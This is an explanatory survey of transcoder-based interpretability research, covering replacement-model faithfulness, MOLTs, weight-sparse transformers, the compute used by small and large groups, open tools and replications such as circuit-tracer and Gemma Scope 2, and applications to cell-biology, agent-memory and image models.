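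Replacing the MLP layer with the intact transcoder raised the loss to about that of a Pythia checkpoint trained on a quarter of the data. Replacing all the feature strengths with Llama's estimates raised it further, to about that of a checkpoint trained on 10% to 15% of the data, which was hardly better than deleting the layer's output.

The main problem is that Llama wrongly switches on many inactive features. Only 32 features are active at a time, but Llama would switch on more than 300 others even if the descriptions ruled out 99% of the inactive ones. They ruled out only about 80%, so Llama wrongly switched on more than 6,500. Paulo and Belrose rescaled the estimates to match how often each feature is actually active, but this also switched off many features that should have been on.

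This test evaluates the features' one-sentence labels, and the transcoder's features could be faithful even if those labels are too vague. But anyone reading an attribution graph relies on such labels. A label like "present-tense verbs" may be precise enough for following a circuit but far too vague for predicting when the feature will be active.

### Sparse mixtures of linear transforms

Some researchers have concluded that single features are the wrong units for describing a computation. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. Larger CLTs had even more specialised features.

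In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues proposed a replacement for MLP layers that they call a MOLT. Where a transcoder feature always writes the same direction, a MOLT's unit applies a matrix to whatever is in the stream:

MOLT(x) = s₁T₁x + s₂T₂x + s₃T₃x + …

Each T is a learned matrix, and each s is a strength that is zero on most tokens. In principle, one such unit could turn any country into its capital, while a transcoder might need a feature for each country. To limit the number of parameters, each matrix can pass on only a limited number of independent directions, from 32 to 512.

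On the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smallest MOLTs had lower error than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation, at the same number of active units. On the 18-layer model, the MOLTs' Jacobians were also substantially closer to the real layer's than the transcoders' were. The transcoders' Jacobians became less accurate with size, which agrees with the perturbation tests. The difference between MOLTs and transcoders is partly structural, because a single MOLT unit can respond to hundreds of directions in its input, while a transcoder feature can respond to only one.

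Counting active units makes MOLTs look better than they are, because one unit can do far more than one feature can. Units are also harder to understand than features. It was often clear when a unit was active, for example on Spanish text or full stops, but less clear what its matrix did. In attribution graphs, some units performed recognisable operations, while others seemed redundant, such as a "France" unit that carried a link from a "France" feature to a "Paris" feature.

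As they published, Lindsey and colleagues learned that Oldfield and colleagues had developed a very similar design, called Mixture of Decoders, and they updated their post to compare the two. Mixture of Decoders saves parameters by building all the matrices from a shared set of vectors, which each unit rescales differently, and it doesn't restrict how many directions a matrix can pass on. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that their own smaller matrices encourage narrower and more readable operations, but they hadn't tested the two designs against each other and weren't confident which was better.

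### Models trained with sparse weights

A more drastic way to avoid an unfaithful replacement is to train a model that people can read directly, so that it needs no replacement. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues did this at OpenAI in 2025, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

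The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks and searched for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could do each one. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same loss on its training data. Keeping only a task's circuit preserved performance on that task, and deleting only that circuit severely reduced it.

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to select the position it attends to, and copies the second neuron's signal. The circuit explains the attention step that Anthropic's graphs leave out.

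Another circuit let the researchers correctly predict an error on unfamiliar inputs. The model chooses whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. This average should shrink as a list gets longer, so the researchers expected the model to choose wrongly on long nested lists. Both the extracted circuit and the full model made this error.

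These circuits only explain models that nobody would otherwise use, because weight-sparse models are very inefficient to train and run. Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. Keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights is still hard. Interpreting each circuit took about a day of a researcher's time, even though the team had picked tasks that looked simple.

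To explain existing models, the researchers also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations before every attention and MLP layer. They trained the pair to keep predicting well when a run switches from one model to the other partway through. The results are preliminary. Like a transcoder, a bridged model is a replacement trained to match another model's activations, so it would need the same perturbation tests.

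## People, computing power and released tools

The MATS team had small grants and donated computing time, while Anthropic's team worked at a company that trains its own large models. The table compares the resources behind *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* and *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen and colleagues. GPUs are the processors researchers usually use to train neural networks, and the A100 is a GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2020.

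| | MATS team | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 3 | 27 |
| Models studied | GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B (120 million to 1.4 billion parameters) | An 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Features | 294,912 in the twelve GPT-2 small transcoders together | 300,000 to 10 million (18-layer model); 300,000 to 30 million (Haiku) |
| Training text | 60 million tokens per transcoder | About 3 billion tokens (largest 18-layer run) and 16 billion (largest Haiku run) |
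| Hardware | One A100 per run, for 30 minutes to 3.5 hours | Many processors per run; hours not published |

AI Safety Support Ltd gave Dunefsky and Chlenski a grant. Dunefsky also had a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, and Chlenski had a graduate fellowship from the US National Science Foundation. Yale University, where Dunefsky was based, provided the computing time. Much of what the team needed was already free, including the language models, the training text and two software libraries: TransformerLens, for looking inside models, and SAELens, for training SAEs. Joseph Bloom, who wrote SAELens, advised the team on extending it to transcoders.

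The author counts understate the difference in labour. Eight of Anthropic's 27 authors were core contributors, and other teams at the company trained the two language models and ran the computing cluster.

### Estimating the computing power

The MATS team did about 200 training runs on rented cloud machines to find good settings for its twelve GPT-2 small transcoders. Each run took roughly half an hour, for a total of about 100 GPU-hours, and none of the results appear in the paper. Training the final twelve transcoders would have taken about six GPU-hours.

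Anthropic has not published how much computing power it used to train its own CLTs. Ameisen and colleagues estimate how much another group would need to train one on Google's Gemma 2 models. For the 2-billion-parameter model, a CLT with 2 million features, trained on 1 billion tokens, would take about 210 hours on an H100, the A100's successor. For the 9-billion-parameter model, a CLT with 5 million features, trained on 3 billion tokens, would take about 3,844 hours.

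The smaller of these runs would take about twice as many GPU-hours as the whole MATS search, and the larger one 38 times as many. But the MATS search included 200 runs. Training one CLT would take 210 GPU-hours, 35 times the six needed for a full set of GPT-2 transcoders. An H100 is also roughly three times as fast as an A100 at this kind of arithmetic.

Even that understates the gap. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. A GPT-2 small transcoder has 24,576 features, each with an encoder vector and a decoder vector of 768 numbers, which makes about 38 million parameters. If all twelve transcoders saw 60 million tokens, the total is

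12 × 6 × 38 million × 60 million ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁷ operations

Anthropic estimates 3.8 × 10²⁰ floating-point operations for the smaller Gemma model, over 2,000 times as many. An A100 could in principle do the arithmetic for one GPT-2 transcoder in a minute or two, so most of each half-hour run was presumably spent on other work, such as running GPT-2 and loading text.

Anthropic's largest runs probably used far more compute than either Gemma estimate. The largest Haiku CLT had six times as many features as the one proposed for Gemma 2 9B and was trained on over five times as many tokens. If Haiku had the same number of layers and width as Gemma 2 9B, the run would have taken around 120,000 H100-hours. Anthropic has not disclosed Haiku's dimensions, so the true figure could be several times higher or lower.

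The MATS transcoders had 12 × 24,576 = 294,912 features in total, almost exactly as many as Anthropic's smallest CLTs. But the average feature in the 18-layer model's CLT has nine decoder vectors instead of one, which gives it about five times as many weights as a per-layer feature would have for the same residual stream.

### What each group released

The MATS team published its code and trained GPT-2 transcoders with the April 2024 forum post, and *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* has linked to the code since its first version. People can browse Dunefsky and colleagues' features on Neuronpedia without installing anything. The case studies never used more than 6 GB of GPU memory, so anyone with the skills could repeat them on one of the many gaming computers that have this much.

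Anthropic published its methods in detail, including pseudocode for pruning graphs, advice on spreading a CLT over many processors, and the code for its interactive interface. It kept both Haiku and the 18-layer model private, along with their CLTs. Outsiders can try the method on other models and examine the graphs that Anthropic chose to publish, but they can't trace a new prompt through Haiku to see how typical those graphs are.

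### circuit-tracer and the replications

Two months after *Circuit Tracing*, Anthropic released circuit-tracer, a free library for making attribution graphs. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed the library, with Ameisen and Lindsey as mentors. Hanna and Piotrowski were fellows in Anthropic's own program, not MATS. Decode Research added the library to its site, Neuronpedia, so that people could make graphs without writing code. Hanna had earlier led the study of GPT-2's "greater-than" circuit that the MATS team revisited, and Piotrowski later co-wrote the 2026 comparison of transcoders with neurons.

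Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) report that their library, *circuit-tracer*, can handle models of up to 14 billion parameters, while earlier open tools for the same task stopped at 2 billion. It doesn't train transcoders, because several libraries already did that. It saves memory by keeping the decoders on disk until they're needed, which lets Gemma 2 2B fit on the free GPUs in Google Colab.

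They used it to repeat two Haiku findings on Gemma 2 2B. For the first, which used the Dallas prompt, they trained a CLT with 2.5 million features. The graph again contained features for Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin". They multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times the strength they had on a prompt about Oakland. Gemma's probability for "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer, at 30%.

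The second finding was that models represent an idea separately from the language they express it in. Given the Spanish for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays", Gemma normally continues in Spanish about basketball. When the researchers reversed the features for Spanish, Gemma continued in English with a phrase about the Boston Celtics. They used per-layer transcoders that Google DeepMind had already published, so this result didn't require a CLT.

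The original researchers' own mentees picked out these successes, which are therefore better evidence that the method works on a small open model than that it works reliably. Other groups wrote their own versions. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released a library called Attribute. The interpretability company Goodfire trained CLTs and used them to study GPT-2's greater-than circuit. Its best one matched 59% of tokens with 79 features active. In *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, Goodfire describes this result as consistent with Anthropic's. These replications had some help. Lin (2025) writes in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* that Anthropic's researchers spent a good deal of time helping other organisations implement the method properly.

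In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind published a joint account of this work on Neuronpedia. By then, visitors to the site had made over 7,000 graphs. The graphs generally made sense but had gaps, and in many, error nodes blocked the important circuits. The models were small, so their behavior was often less interesting than what Anthropic had found in Haiku.

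The five organisations also compared eleven kinds of transcoder. On GPT-2, CLTs generally did better than per-layer transcoders, though not dramatically, even with the same number of parameters. They also tested Paulo and colleagues' expectation that skip transcoders would be better for circuits. Skip connections reduced reconstruction error but didn't raise the replacement score, which is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to tokens. The researchers suspect that a skip connection passes on errors from earlier layers along with the useful signal.

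In another test, they trained a set of GPT-2 skip transcoders further to match the model's final predictions. The gap between the model's predictions and those made with the transcoders, measured as KL divergence, fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705. A replacement can therefore match a model's outputs more closely while explaining slightly less of how the model produces them.

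Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic found that training a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) worked significantly worse unless they shuffled the data token by token. The five organisations found that skipping the shuffle made training less stable but hardly changed the final result. The difference affects who can train a CLT, because full shuffling requires saving the model's activations first. For a billion tokens from every layer of a Llama model with a billion parameters, that takes over 130 terabytes. EleutherAI's training library for groups with few GPUs computes activations as it goes and stores none of them.

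### Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope releases

Most people who use transcoders depend on sets that others have trained and published. The first Gemma Scope release, from 2024, included the Gemma 2 2B transcoders that circuit-tracer used at its launch. Google DeepMind released a much larger successor in December 2025. Callum McDougall, who had co-written *Circuit Tracing*, led that project, and Nanda advised on it.

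McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, provide transcoders with and without skip connections for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Although their laboratory is very well equipped, they chose to train CLTs only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters, because the computation required rises steeply with the number of layers. They reduced this computation by skipping calculations for inactive features and by building each CLT's starting weights from transcoders they had already trained.

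McDougall and colleagues agree with Anthropic that CLTs give more compact graphs than per-layer transcoders. They also found that skip connections helped both kinds of transcoder, which seems to conflict with the five organisations' result. But they measured how few features account for most of the influence on the output, rather than how much of that influence traces back to tokens. They illustrate the benefit with a single acronym prompt.

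In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall and colleagues write that, despite the release, Google DeepMind's interpretability team has given fundamental work on tools like SAEs a lower priority. They are more interested in using such tools to debug strange behaviour. They list as an open problem whether per-layer transcoders can reveal input-independent circuits from weights. Finding such circuits was the MATS team's main reason for training transcoders in 2024.

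### Which results needed a laboratory

The main obstacle to reproducing the Haiku results was access to the model. Anthropic keeps Haiku's weights private, so an outside group could not have trained transcoders on it even with more funding. This matters because several of the behaviours Anthropic studied, such as refusing disguised requests, are hard to find or absent in models the size of GPT-2.

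The experiments on how CLTs change with size needed money more than access. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, Anthropic's estimates for Gemma 2 come to about $630 for the 2B model and $11,500 for the 9B model, if the first run works. The MATS team did about 17 trial runs for every GPT-2 transcoder it kept, and a search on that scale would bring the cost for the 2B model to over $10,000. A small group could still afford this with a grant, but it would also need engineers who can train one network across many GPUs.

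Much of the other work needed neither. The formula for contributions takes a page of algebra, and the blind case studies ran on a modest GPU. The clearest demonstration that a CLT can skip a real step used a two-layer network whose weights the researchers had set by hand. A student could have run Olah's experiment with absolute values as easily as he did at Anthropic.

Small groups did rely on large companies for released models, without which the MATS team would have had little to study. Companies had paid to train GPT-2, Gemma, Llama and Qwen. Google DeepMind and Anthropic's fellows also supplied many of the transcoders.

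### Cell biology and other uses

Researchers have also applied transcoders to models that process something other than ordinary text. In *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Hosokawa, Kawakami and colleagues (2025) applied them to a 410-million-parameter model that reads a list of a cell's genes, ordered mainly by how active they are, and predicts the cell's type. The model is a much smaller relative of C2S Scale, a 27-billion-parameter model of cells that helped researchers find a potential pathway for treating cancer. Google DeepMind (2025) mentions C2S Scale as an example of abilities that appear only in large models.

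The team, from the University of Tokyo and its hospital, trained a transcoder for each layer on data from heart cells. The team used 60 million tokens, the same number as the MATS team, and followed the MATS method for tracing circuits. For a cell from the lining of an artery, the circuit included strong contributions from features for *VWF*, *PTPRB* and *SPARCL1*, three genes that biologists already associate with such cells.

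This evidence is encouraging but quite weak. Replacing all the MLP layers raised the model's loss from 2.48 to 4.63, so the typical probability it gave to the correct token fell from about 8% to 1%. Only 7 of 20 randomly chosen features responded consistently to a particular gene or gene family. Many features in the circuit responded to the wording of the prompt instead, and the researchers picked out the gene features by hand. They didn't test whether suppressing those features changed the prediction. The circuit agrees with known biology but hasn't yet led to any new biological findings.

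In 2026, researchers used transcoders both as ready-made tools and as a starting point for new designs. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) uses the per-layer transcoders that Hanna published for Qwen 3 to study how AI agents handle stored information in models of four sizes. An attribution graph explains only one prompt. The researchers partly made up for this by making a graph for each of many examples and keeping the 50 to 200 features that recurred. They then checked whether changing these features had more effect than changing random ones from the same layers. However, they traced only examples that the model had got right, so the circuits do little to explain why an agent's memory fails.

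*DifFRACT* applies transcoders to an image-generation model. The model builds a picture over several steps, so the transcoders also need the current step as an input. Like the MATS team, *DifFRACT* uses transcoders rather than SAEs in order to trace circuits.

OpenMOSS, a group based at Fudan University, has worked on attention, which most transcoder graphs leave out. Its "complete replacement models" combine transcoders for the MLP layers with Lorsa, a sparse replacement for attention. Neuronpedia now offers graphs of this kind for Qwen3-1.7B. They show attention features as triangles and transcoder features as circles. When a user selects a triangle, the site lists the features that led the model to attend where it did.
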